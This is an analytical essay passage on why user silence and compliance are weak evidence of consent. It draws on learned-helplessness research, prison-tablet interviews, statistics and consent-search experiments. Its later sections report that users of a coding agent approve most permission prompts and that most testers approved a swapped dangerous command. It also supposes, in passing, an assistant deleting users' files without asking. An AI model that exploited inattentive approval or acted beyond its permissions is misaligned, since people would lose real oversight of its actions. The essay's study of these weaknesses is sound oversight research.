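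The article calls this learned helplessness, but if the tool really does ignore corrections, users are right to stop making them. They should start again if the company fixes the tool and tells them, whereas helpless users might not. Users who stopped for good reason need a tool that responds to them, and a cheerful message encouraging them to use the feedback button would only waste more of their time.

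People can also give up because of a mistaken belief, without being helpless. Suppose the office worker searches the settings for ten minutes, misses the right menu, and concludes that she can't get the prompt back. Her conclusion is false but reasonable. If a colleague shows her the menu, she will change the setting that afternoon. A helpless person might look at the same menu and think it probably won't work, or try it once and not notice that it worked. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes this as a perception, learned from earlier failures, that can make it harder for people to judge objectively whether an effort is worthwhile.

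Prisons are a clear case where resignation seems largely correct. For *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) spoke with 12 formerly incarcerated people and 5 relatives of current or former prisoners about the tablets and kiosks that American prisons provide. Two companies control an estimated 80 percent or more of this market, and the prison chooses between them. Participants described staff reading and blocking their messages, sometimes without telling them. One said that a message cost 50 cents, while prison jobs paid about 20 cents an hour.

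They used the devices anyway because they wanted to talk to their families. "You give consent by being there," one of them said. Another complained after the prison cut off contact with her family, then learned she couldn't appeal. A third described reporting a problem and ending up "completely defeated", with nobody accountable. A company that looked only at usage would see customers who pay high prices and keep coming back.

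Eiger and colleagues recruited participants in the Puget Sound region through advocacy organisations and then through people the participants knew, so their findings can't show how common resignation is among prisoners. They did not interview prison staff or the companies, and some complaints may have been more effective than the participants realised. But the study does show people explaining why they stopped voicing objections they still held strongly.

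After leaving prison, one participant still hesitated before searching the internet and worried that they weren't allowed on social media. This looks a little like the behaviour of the dogs in the box, who acted as though they still couldn't escape the shocks, as had been true in the hammock. But fear of breaking a rule would explain it just as well as helplessness, and a person on supervised release may have good reason to be careful.

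### Does a result about shock apply to software?

A sceptic could reasonably say that learned helplessness mostly doesn't apply to users. The dogs in Seligman's experiments were harnessed and in severe pain, while someone using an irritating assistant can close the window or complain to a friend. UXmatters makes the two situations look more alike than they are by calling the electric shocks "mild", when Seligman and colleagues called them "severe" and "traumatic".

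The effect can also be brief and narrow. In the first dog experiments, it vanished if 48 hours passed between the inescapable shocks and the test, and in rats it usually lasts two or three days. *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975) found that inescapable shock made rats worse at escaping when escape took three bar presses, but not when it took fewer. If users were similar, a discouraged user would still press a one-click Undo button but might not finish a complaint form.

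The sceptic's best point is that complaining can take more time than it is worth. A dog in the box was obviously wrong to stay put, since a single jump would have saved it up to 50 seconds of shock. But if a complaint takes a user ten minutes and has a one-in-fifty chance of getting a minor annoyance fixed, she can know that complaining sometimes works and still reasonably decide not to bother. Her silence isn't helplessness, or even resignation in the strict sense, because she doesn't believe that objecting changes nothing. She lacks an effective refusal because the one available takes too much time.

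However, Hiroto's students became passive after hearing a tone they rated as only moderately unpleasant, and unsolvable problems had a similar effect, so severe pain isn't necessary. People also use software every day, which gives them less time to recover than a two-day break in a laboratory. Five of the six dogs that failed most often in the 1967 test failed on every trial again a week later, and Seligman and colleagues thought the further shocks the dogs had received in the box had prolonged the effect.

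Daily use of an unresponsive product can't prove that a user is helpless, because she is right to expect no response. Helplessness would show only if she still didn't try after the company had fixed the product and made sure she knew. The experiments suggest this could happen but don't show how many users would behave that way. Most users who have given up are probably resigned, rightly or wrongly, and many others have decided that complaining isn't worth the effort. Learned helplessness is most plausible among people who had to use an unresponsive system for a long time and blame themselves for their trouble with it.

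### Other reasons for silence

Suppose forty people in the office received the update and none of them has objected. Some like the new arrangement, and others would be equally happy with the old one. Neither group is hiding a complaint, so a company would be wrong to assume that every quiet customer is unhappy.

Some people are unaware of a problem, like the office worker who doesn't know a clause is missing from her contract. Others are inattentive because they have closed so many notices that they close the next one out of habit, even when it clearly describes a change they would mind if they read about it.

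A junior clerk dislikes a software update but is afraid to object, because her manager chose the software and she is up for promotion. Her team leader also dislikes it, but he tells a meeting that it's wonderful, because the director thinks so. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. The team leader's false praise does more harm than his silence would have, because others in the room may conclude that they are the only ones who dislike the update, and then keep quiet or praise it themselves.

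Finally, some people stay quiet because they have adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have shrunk to fit the options they believe they have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A user who has adapted in this way missed the old prompt in the first week, but now she sincerely thinks that approving each change was a chore.

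People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may come to want very little, and can then report being satisfied while they lack food or education. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum saw this as a serious problem for using satisfaction to judge how well people's lives are going. Nussbaum's answer was to look at what people are able to do and be, as well as what they want.

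Another philosopher, Serene Khader, warns against concluding that such people can't think for themselves. Someone who accepts a bad arrangement may be making the best of poor options or protecting something she values more, and may still want the arrangement to change. The prison interviews illustrate her point. One participant called the gratitude people felt for bad devices "technology Stockholm syndrome", and another said they felt lucky when a call worked for a full 20 minutes. A company that asked for a rating just after that call might get five stars. Yet the same people criticised the devices in detail, so they seem to have lowered their expectations without changing what they wanted.

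Khader's warning applies to software companies too. Everyone adjusts to limits, and much of that adjustment is healthy. If a company could dismiss any sincere "I'm fine with it" as an adaptive preference, it could replace its users' judgement with its own whenever it liked. A company that suspects an adaptive preference needs some support for that suspicion, such as evidence that people who try the alternative tend to prefer it.

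People in these states would act differently if they had a way to refuse that worked. Suppose the company adds a button that permanently restores the old prompt, and everyone is told about it. Pressing it has no drawbacks, and nobody else at work can see who has pressed it.

| Why she is quiet | What she would probably do with the button |
|---|---|
| Content | Leave it alone |
| Indifferent | Leave it alone, or press it on a whim |
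| Unaware of the problem | Leave it alone until she discovers the missing clause |
| Inattentive from habit | Close the message about the button along with all the others |
| Afraid | Press it, if she trusts that nobody will find out |
| Hiding her view | Press it, and perhaps go on praising the update in meetings |
| Adapted | Leave it alone at first, and perhaps change her mind if she tries the old prompt again |
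| Resigned, correctly or by mistake | Press it, once she believes that it works |
| Helpless | Leave it alone, or press it once and stop, until she has repeatedly seen it work |

The inattentive user has no effective way to refuse, because she doesn't know about the button. The frightened user doesn't have one either, unless she believes that pressing the button is private.

One person can also be in several of these states at once or move from one to another. The office worker might at first fear her manager, then become resigned when a colleague's complaint goes unanswered, and a year later sincerely prefer the update, all without any change in the log.

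## Why silence alone cannot separate consent from helplessness

All nine kinds of quiet user in that table leave the same log, one with no objections in it. A company might still hope that the silence makes contentment likelier than helplessness. An argument with three premises shows that it doesn't:

1. Content people have no reason to object, so they stay silent.
2. Helpless people have reason to object, but they stay silent too.
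3. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if the evidence is likelier under the first than under the second.

So silence is not evidence for contentment over helplessness. If, before reading a user's log, the company thought she was three times as likely to be content as helpless, it should still think so afterwards.

A smoke alarm has the same limitation. It stays silent when there is no fire, but also during a fire if its battery is dead. Silence rules out a fire only if the alarm works, so alarms have a test button to check that they do.

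The argument applies to resigned people as well as helpless ones, since both have stopped objecting. From here on, "given up" means either. The argument also applies to people who consent, because someone who has freely accepted an update usually leaves an empty log too.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument precise:

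*P*(content | silent) / *P*(given up | silent) = [*P*(content) / *P*(given up)] × [*P*(silent | content) / *P*(silent | given up)]

The left side gives the odds after the company has seen the silence. The first bracket gives the odds before, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the silence should change the odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose 600 users are content and 250 have given up, so the odds that a user is content are 2.4 to 1. The first two premises are only roughly true, since a few people in each group will object to something. If 1 percent of content users and 3 percent of those who have given up object, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. A user's silence then raises the odds only to about 2.45 to 1, which is too little to show whether that user is content.

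The ratio can also fall below 1. Content users often ask for small improvements because they expect to get them, and some systems log these requests as complaints. If 5 percent of content users make such requests, compared with 1 percent of those who have given up, the ratio is 0.96. Silence is then very slight evidence that a user has given up.

### Two populations with the same log

Two hypothetical products, A and B, have 1,000 users each. In A, 600 users are content, 150 are dissatisfied, and 250 are resigned and never complain. In B, 850 are content and 150 are dissatisfied. If 60 percent of the dissatisfied users complain in both cases, each product gets 90 complaints and has 910 silent users, although 400 people are unhappy with A and only 150 with B.

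Now suppose 100 of B's 150 dissatisfied users give up on complaining. The other 50 still complain at the old rate, so complaints fall from 90 to 30.

| | A | B | B after 100 users give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 600 | 850 | 850 |
| Dissatisfied, not given up | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Given up | 250 | 0 | 100 |
| Complaints | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Silent users | 910 | 910 | 970 |
| Voice rate among all unhappy users | 22.5% | 60% | 20% |

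Complaints about B have dropped by two thirds, but nobody is better off. If the company had just released an update, the team behind it would probably take credit for the drop. The update might have caused it by moving the complaint form to a page that few people can find.

The two products look alike because a complaint rate is the share of users who are unhappy multiplied by the voice rate among them. For A that is 40% × 22.5%, and for B it is 15% × 60%, both of which equal 9%. A company that sees only the 9% cannot work out either factor without knowing the other.

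Even with a thumbs-up button, a company cannot tell how many of its users are satisfied. Suppose 2 percent of conversations get a thumbs-up and 4 percent get a thumbs-down. This could happen if 80 percent of users are satisfied, and one in 40 of them clicks, compared with one in five of the dissatisfied. It could also happen if only 40 percent are satisfied, and one in 20 of them clicks, compared with one in 15 of the dissatisfied. The company has only two measurements for three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied and the click rate of each group.

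Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how much this matters in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, using simulated clicks on a public set of AI answers and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Statistical models without outside knowledge of the click rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points when estimating the share of good answers. With rough estimates of those rates, their best model was off by 4 to 13 points, while a simple average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43.

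Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco say that any company can get the estimates it needs from its own feedback channel. This seems optimistic. One of those estimates is how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, which depends on both how many users are unhappy and how readily unhappy users click. If some unhappy users gave up clicking, the company would see fewer thumbs-down and could easily conclude that its answers had improved.

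### Silence as missing data

Statisticians would treat the 910 silent users as missing data. The 90 users who complained wrote because they were unhappy, so their complaints are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. The data are "missing not at random", which means that the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been. If a computer fault had instead deleted 910 survey answers at random, the company could estimate them from the 90 that survived.

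The company can still work out which values are possible. Assume that everyone who complains is unhappy, and let *s* be the unknown share of silent users who are content:

content share = (0.09 × 0) + (0.91 × *s*)

Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, the share of users who are content can be anything from 0 to 91 percent. At 0 percent, all 1,000 users are unhappy and 910 of them say nothing. At 91 percent, every silent user is content. A's 60 percent and B's 85 percent both fall within this range, and nothing in the log favours one over the other.

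*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the general formula, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski. If people can give a rating from 1 to *M*, the gap between the lowest and highest possible averages is (*M* − 1) times the share of ratings that are missing, and no method can narrow it without further assumptions. If 91 percent of users on a five-star scale gave no rating, the gap would be 3.64 stars.

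The formula also implies that the company knows less when there are fewer complaints. After 100 of B's users give up, the range widens to between 0 and 97 percent. If nobody complained, it would run from 0 to 100 percent, so the company would have learned nothing about how many of its users were content.

Ranges of this kind are often too wide to be informative, as Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*. To get a single figure, a company usually has to make untestable assumptions about the missing answers, as Horowitz and Manski (1995) found for surveys that some people don't answer. If it assumes that at least one in five unhappy users complains, the 90 complaints represent at most 450 unhappy people, and between 55 and 91 percent of users are content. If it assumes at least one in two, the range shrinks to between 82 and 91 percent. The log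 is consistent with both A and B, but this narrower range would be right for B and badly wrong for A.

Chen and colleagues propose narrowing the range by having a language model predict each customer's satisfaction from the conversation transcript, including for customers who left no rating. The predictions don't have to be accurate, but among customers who are equally satisfied (and alike in whatever else the company has recorded about them), they must not depend on whether the customer left a rating. In tests that combined real customer-service dialogues with partly artificial data, this method made the range about 89 percent narrower, and the condition seemed to hold at least approximately.

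The method probably fails for people who have given up. A customer who has stopped leaving ratings may also have stopped arguing in the chat. The model would then predict higher satisfaction for her than for an equally unhappy customer who still does both. The method works best for people who are silent in one channel but speak freely in another.

### What someone wants and how she chooses

A result about AI systems that learn from people suggests that the difficulty goes beyond missing ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what she does, and they usually assume that she is good at getting it, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

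They describe a person by two things that nobody can see directly. One is a reward function *R*, which records how much she wants each thing she could do in each situation. The other is a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy *π*, which is what she does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer knows the policy *π* and wants to find the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For any observed behaviour, they construct a planner that produces it regardless of what the person wants. They call this planner "indifferent", and it closely resembles a helpless user, who does nothing whether she loves the update or hates it.

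The office worker never presses Undo. That fits at least three explanations:

- She likes the update, and leaving Undo alone gets her what she wants.
- She dislikes it, but she would leave Undo alone whatever she wanted.
- She dislikes it, and she always does the opposite of what would help her.

The third explanation is silly, but it fits her behaviour as well as the other two. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything she would do.

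Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. An indifferent planner takes hardly any more information to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of a person has to include her many biases. This argument is weaker than the theorem, because they only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. The shortest way to predict everything a person does may be to describe her wants and limitations. Whether they are right hardly matters in the office worker's case, because "she likes it" and "she has given up" are both short, familiar explanations.

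Most people would infer that a man who orders pizza every Friday likes pizza, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements all the time and often agree on them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone.

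One such assumption is that people usually take an easy route to what they want if they know about it. This is enough to settle the pizza case, but not the office worker's. Her silence fits the assumption whether she is content or resigned, because if she is resigned, she doesn't believe there is a route. A company needs a stronger assumption to read silence as approval. For example, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* treats simply moving on as a positive sign, which assumes that a dissatisfied user would usually have said something.

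What a resigned user believes therefore matters as much as what she wants. Suppose she weighs up whether to complain. Let *b* be what she would gain if the company restored her old prompt, *q* the chance she gives a complaint of succeeding, and *c* what it costs her to complain, with *b* and *c* both measured in minutes of her time. If she is reasonable, she complains when *q* × *b* is greater than *c*. Her silence shows only that

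*b* ≤ *c* / *q*

If a user thinks a ten-minute complaint has a one-in-fifty chance of restoring her old prompt, her silence shows that the prompt is worth no more than 500 minutes to her. She could be losing a full working day to the update that replaced it and still be right not to complain. If she thinks a complaint has no chance, she could stay silent however much she minds. But if she knows that a five-second click will restore the prompt, her silence shows that she would gain almost nothing from having it back. The conditions that Simmons sets for silence to express consent, such as knowing how to object and finding it easy, also make silence better evidence of what someone wants.

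The inequality also has two unknowns, what a user wants and what she believes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, and behaviour alone does not reveal both unknowns. An observer who knows what a user wants can work out her beliefs, and one who assumes her beliefs are correct can work out what she wants. Observers usually assume correct beliefs, but that assumption fails for a user who wrongly believes that nobody reads complaints. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers can never realistically remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A one-click button that users know about and trust may be such a domain, though a helpless user might still not press it.

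### What silence does rule out

Silence is some evidence of contentment. In population A, 60 percent of all users are content, but among silent users the figure is 600 out of 910, or about 66 percent. The share is higher because some of the unhappy users complained and so are not in the silent group. A company that knew it had population A would be right to raise its estimate that a silent user is content from 60 to about 66 percent.

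But the whole increase comes from leaving out the 90 people who complained. The silent group still includes all 600 content users and all 250 who have given up, so the odds that a user is content rather than resigned remain 2.4 to 1. The share who have given up also rises, from 25 percent of all users to about 27 percent of the silent ones. Silence makes it less likely that a user is angry and willing to write in, and makes every other explanation slightly more likely.

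Even this modest gain depends on unhappy people speaking up more often than content ones, and on eBay the opposite seems to have been true. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002, where buyers and sellers could rate each other after the sale. Buyers left feedback on 68 percent of the auctions, and 99 percent of it was positive, yet Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only about 79 percent of buyers were satisfied.

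The simplest model puts the share of satisfied buyers slightly higher, at 81.5 percent. It estimates that satisfied buyers left feedback 82 percent of the time, the very dissatisfied 41 percent, and the mildly dissatisfied less than 2 percent. These rates imply that about 55 percent of the silent buyers were dissatisfied to some degree. Knowing only that a buyer had said nothing should therefore have lowered the estimated chance that she was satisfied from 81.5 percent to about 45 percent.

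Dellarocas and Wood did get information out of silence, but not from silence alone. They first proved that feedback alone does not reveal both how people felt and how often each group reports. They then assumed that traders either report honestly or say nothing, and used the fact that both sides of each sale could leave feedback. When a buyer was silent, the seller had often commented on the same sale, and the combinations of comments and silences gave them enough equations to solve for the unknowns. Their simplest model also assumed that neither trader's decision to comment depended on the other's. Their later models drop this assumption because traders did respond to each other's feedback.

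A chatbot user has no trading partner who files a second report. A company could look for a substitute, such as a colleague who works on the same documents, but it would then rely on more than the user's silence.

### If few people have given up

Helplessness may be so rare that companies can ignore it. Population A has 250 resigned users only because the example assumes them. Another population, with 840 content users, 150 dissatisfied ones and 10 resigned ones, would also produce 90 complaints and 910 silent users. Only about 1 percent of those silent users would be resigned, and a company that treated silence as contentment would be right more than nine times out of ten.

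If giving up is rare, most quiet users are probably not secretly in despair. But silence can't show that giving up is rare, so a company needs some other reason to believe it. A free photo app with a dozen rivals might have one, since unhappy users can easily leave, but a company that sells tablets to prisons does not.

Learned helplessness in the strict sense may well be rare, but resignation produces the same silence. Of the 910 silent users in this population, 60 are unhappy and haven't given up, but didn't complain this time.

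A small share of users can also matter when there are many users or the harm is serious. If the product had ten million users in the same proportions, 100,000 of them would have given up. That may be acceptable when the company is deciding where to put a menu, but much harder to accept when it is deciding whether users mind an assistant deleting their files without asking.

### Longer records and occasional protests

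Resigned and content users may look the same during a single month of silence, but their histories could differ. Someone who has given up on a product often objected to it first. Suppose 40 percent of A's resigned users complained at least once last year, compared with 5 percent of its content users. Of the users who complained then and are silent now, 100 are resigned and 30 are content. The company should worry about this group, especially if it never fixed what they complained about.

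The history helps here because it contains complaints. It gives a weaker hint about users who have never complained. Among A's users with no complaint on file, 570 are content and 150 are resigned, so the odds that such a user is content rise from 2.4 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. Many of those 150 may have learned from another product that complaining is useless, and never tried it with this one.

More data can separate consenting users from helpless ones only if the two groups behave differently somewhere in it. Alpay and Alpay (2026) state formally in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that if two situations would produce identical records, a longer record cannot separate them, though asking the person or changing her situation might.

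How much the company can infer also depends on what it assumes about how people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still working out how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as she can, it can in general identify her preferred action in each situation but learns nothing about how she ranks the alternatives. For a user who has learned that complaints go nowhere, the preferred action is to stay silent, which the company could already see.

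People who have given up still protest sometimes, just as some of the helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier. If a tenth of A's 250 resigned users complain in a given month, 225 stay silent, and the odds that a silent user is content rather than resigned rise from 2.4:1 to about 2.7:1. For the odds to double, half of the resigned users would have to complain, and it would then be strange to describe them as having given up.

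Silence could become stronger evidence of contentment the longer it lasts. If every resigned user had a one-in-ten chance of complaining each month, independent of earlier months, only about 28 percent would go a year without complaining. Assuming that content users never complain, a full year of silence would then raise the odds that a user is content rather than resigned to about 8.5 to 1. This is the best case for using a longer record, and a company with good reason to believe that the monthly chances are independent could fairly treat a year's silence as evidence of contentment.

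But the chances are probably not independent from month to month. More likely, the same few resigned users lose their temper every month and the rest never write. If the same tenth complain each time, a year of silence rules out only the people already ruled out by the first month, and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 however long the company waits.

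## What compliance shows

Compliance looks like better evidence than silence, because a user who clicks Accept has at least done something. Economists interpret such acts using the theory of revealed preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, without making claims about what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals that she prefers tea, and if she is consistent, she won't buy coffee another day when she could still afford the tea.

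The theory works well for a shopper choosing tea, because she can see both packets, she pays for the one she takes, and nobody minds if she buys neither. But consistent choices are only weak evidence of a preference. A user who clicks Allow on every prompt passes Samuelson's test even if she reads none of them, because she never picks Deny when she could have picked Allow.

### Choices that mislead

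Amartya Sen criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), partly with the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence if he confesses, whatever the other does, but if both confess they will serve longer than if neither does. Suppose both want the shorter sentence but keep quiet because they have a rule against informing on a friend. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that neither man much wants the shorter sentence. Politeness can mislead an observer in the same way when a guest accepts a second helping of a dish she dislikes.

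The economics paper *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's choices from those that represent her actual interests. It argues that the two are more likely to differ when she chooses passively, the choice is complex, she has little experience of it, someone is marketing to her, or the costs and benefits arrive at different times. American workers, for instance, often stay with the pension contribution their employer sets by default, so their savings partly reflect the employer's choice. At least two of these conditions apply to the office worker. She did nothing to get the update, and it saves her clicks today but the missing clause will cause her problems next spring.

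### The options a person believes she has

Let *B* be the set of options that a person believed were open to her. If she picks *x*, she shows at most that she likes *x* at least as much as everything else in *B*. Her choice shows nothing about how she ranks options outside *B*, even those that were available.

Hattie Leath believed that the police had a warrant, so letting them in showed only that she preferred this to obstructing a lawful search. Likewise, the former prisoners who used expensive tablets preferred using them to losing touch with their families, but could still have hated the tablets.

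Refusing also usually has a downside. Compliance, like silence, is weaker evidence of satisfaction the more a person expects to suffer for objecting. Someone who finds refusing very unpleasant may comply with a request she minds a great deal, which would be acquiescence.

### Handing over a phone

Refusing a request can be surprisingly hard even when nobody makes a threat. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) investigated whether outsiders, such as judges, can tell how free people feel to refuse a police search. They ran two experiments with students at a university in the north-eastern United States. In the first, student experimenters in ordinary clothes asked 103 students, one at a time, to unlock their phones and hand them over so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". Another 100 students met the same experimenters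 but only imagined the request.

Of the 103 students who faced the real request, 100 (97.1 percent) handed over their phones. Among those who only imagined it, 27.6 percent predicted that they would comply, and 14.1 percent thought that a reasonable person would. Most of the students used their phones for banking, and half stored passwords or similar information on them. Yet 56 handed them over without hesitating, and only two voiced any unease or objection. A company with a log of this behaviour would see near-total approval and hardly any complaints.

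Sommers and Bohns also asked the students how free, pressured, comfortable and awkward they felt about refusing, and how easy refusing was. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning students felt freer to refuse. Students who had faced the request averaged 3.28, compared with 4.14 for those who imagined it. A product manager who asks herself whether she would object to a new feature is also only imagining the situation, and may overestimate how readily users would say no.

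These results don't show that 97 percent of the students gave up their phones against their will. A score of 3.28 is only a little below the middle of the scale. Some of those who predicted a refusal may have overestimated how much they would mind, especially in a university laboratory where serious harm was unlikely. As Sommers and Bohns acknowledge, some students may also have thought they would lose their $5 payment if they refused.

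In the second experiment, the experimenter told about half of the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or pay. Of these, 83.0 percent complied, compared with 90.4 percent of those who heard only the request. This difference could be due to chance. Among students who heard or read the message, 81 percent knew that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of the rest. But the message did not make the students who faced the request feel significantly freer. Seventeen students who handed over their phones said that a reasonable person would not have done so.

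Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure to comply is social and that information does little to relieve it. I think the second claim is too strong. Each group had only about fifty students, so the results would also fit information reducing compliance by up to about 20 percentage points. Still, most people who knew they could refuse complied, so a notice that says "you can opt out" is not enough to make compliance evidence of agreement.

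Sommers and Bohns favour the explanation that people comply because refusing a direct request implies that the person asking is untrustworthy, which embarrasses both sides. In earlier experiments by Bohns and colleagues, people complied less often with requests made by email or flyer than with requests made in person. This pressure should be weaker in software, because declining a dialog box offends no one. Sommers and Bohns also suggest that some students complied without thinking, which seems at least as likely in front of a screen.

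More people agree to a search than predict they would. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), 92 percent of people let an experimenter read the search history on their phones, but 27 percent of those who imagined the request said they would. The gap also appeared when the experimenter asked to search bags, and in a more representative sample where people could earn money for accurate predictions.

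### Ninety-seven percent approval

A coding agent asks for permission much more often than an experimenter does. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask a developer to approve each command before running it. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

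An approval rate of 97 percent can't show whether users are paying attention, because most commands are safe. Suppose two groups of developers each see 10,000 prompts, 10 of which are for dangerous commands. Both groups refuse some harmless commands, for instance because they have changed their minds about the task.

| | Developers who check every command | Developers who check nothing |
|---|---|---|
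| Dangerous commands refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless commands refused | 290 of 9,990 | 300 of 9,990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Dangerous commands are so rare in this example that catching all of them changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Everyday differences in how often people change their minds would easily hide that.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. These users are willing to say no, so it's less likely that they approve commands out of general passivity, but this doesn't prove that they approve commands without looking. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a developer who rejects a plan may only want to change one step. Finding out whether people check what they approve requires showing them a command they should refuse.

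Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

This resolves the ambiguity because people who check and people who don't should now give different answers. The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows that an approval is weak evidence that a command is harmless. If developers approve about 97 percent of harmless commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.12 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one. A refusal is much stronger evidence of danger, because it is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one. Both ratios are rough, because they combine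 ordinary users' approvals with testers' answers to the swapped prompt.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 percent early on. The obvious explanation is that they paid less attention out of habit. But part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far, because those who click quickly would be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor timed the swap.

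The test also doesn't show why the other 910 testers approved the command. Some may not have read it, while others may have read it without understanding it or assumed that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. None of them was working on their own code, and a developer who could lose her own database might check more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more cautious than usual. I don't know which of these effects is larger.

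Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The test is simple enough that this interest is no reason to dismiss the result. But an independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing, particularly if it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

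### Habit and the layout of the prompt

People were clicking through website prompts long before coding agents existed. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people in the United Kingdom for their first impressions of eight news websites made for the study, each of which opened with a request to track the visitor. The request mentioned no benefit from agreeing, but participants agreed 93.8 percent of the time. They later reported reading the request completely in 10.1 percent of cases, skimming it in 49.6 percent, and not reading it at all in 40.3 percent.

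Seven of the eight requests had designs that favoured agreement, such as a preselected "Agree" or a refusal option that visitors could reach only through "Manage options". These designs made no clear difference. On the one website without them, most participants still chose "Agree". European law requires this kind of clear act rather than silence, yet an active choice can be nearly as uninformative as leaving a preticked box unchanged.

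Graßl and colleagues then reversed the designs to favour refusal and repeated the experiment with 255 new participants. This time people agreed in only 53.2 percent of cases. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half. Both groups came from the same recruitment site under the same rules, so a difference in attitudes to privacy is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap. If people had firm views about tracking, the layout of the request shouldn't have mattered so much.

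The 53.2 percent figure can't be taken as the true rate of agreement. Participants misremembered 15.3 percent of their decisions in this experiment, compared with 2.6 percent in the earlier one, so some of the refusals may have been as thoughtless as the agreements. Participants were also doing a paid task on websites they would never visit again, and may not have cared either way. Asking them how much control they felt doesn't resolve this, because in both experiments they reported slightly more control when one of the two options was harder to reach.

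In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same habit in a study of permission prompts with 16 participants. Beforehand, only 3 said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. These are self-reports from a small group recruited to test the researchers' own tool. During the study, participants chose the ordinary "Always Allow" in only 13.3 percent of decisions, so they may have been more careful than usual or may have exaggerated the habit.

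The researchers' tool lets users limit a standing permission, for example by allowing the agent to search one project folder but not the whole computer. When participants had this choice, they gave standing permissions in 46.3 percent of their decisions. Someone who clicked "Allow Once" in the ordinary version might therefore have been glad to give a narrow standing permission. Her click shows only that she preferred "Allow Once" to the broad permission and to refusal, because the prompt didn't offer a narrow one.

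According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A user who knowingly gives such broad permission has consented to not being asked, but she may still object strongly to a command the agent then runs.

### When compliance is good evidence

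Compliance is good evidence of agreement when people who disagreed would probably have refused. To do so, they would need to notice the request, understand it and be able to refuse effectively. A company can't confirm all of this from its log, but some kinds of compliance are more convincing than others.

An approval means more if the same person turns down things she doesn't want. A developer who regularly rejects flawed plans gives the company reason to believe she wants the plans she accepts, even if she approves her sixtieth command of the day without reading it. But her rejections have to depend on what she wants, because the approvals of someone who rejects four plans in ten at random are no more informative than those of someone who accepts every plan.

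An approval rate that stays the same under different designs is also some evidence of a firm preference, but only if some of those designs favour refusal. In the first cookie experiment, agreement stayed high across all eight websites, which could easily have been mistaken for such a preference. Many people had in fact been agreeing from habit, which became clear only when a layout favoured refusal.

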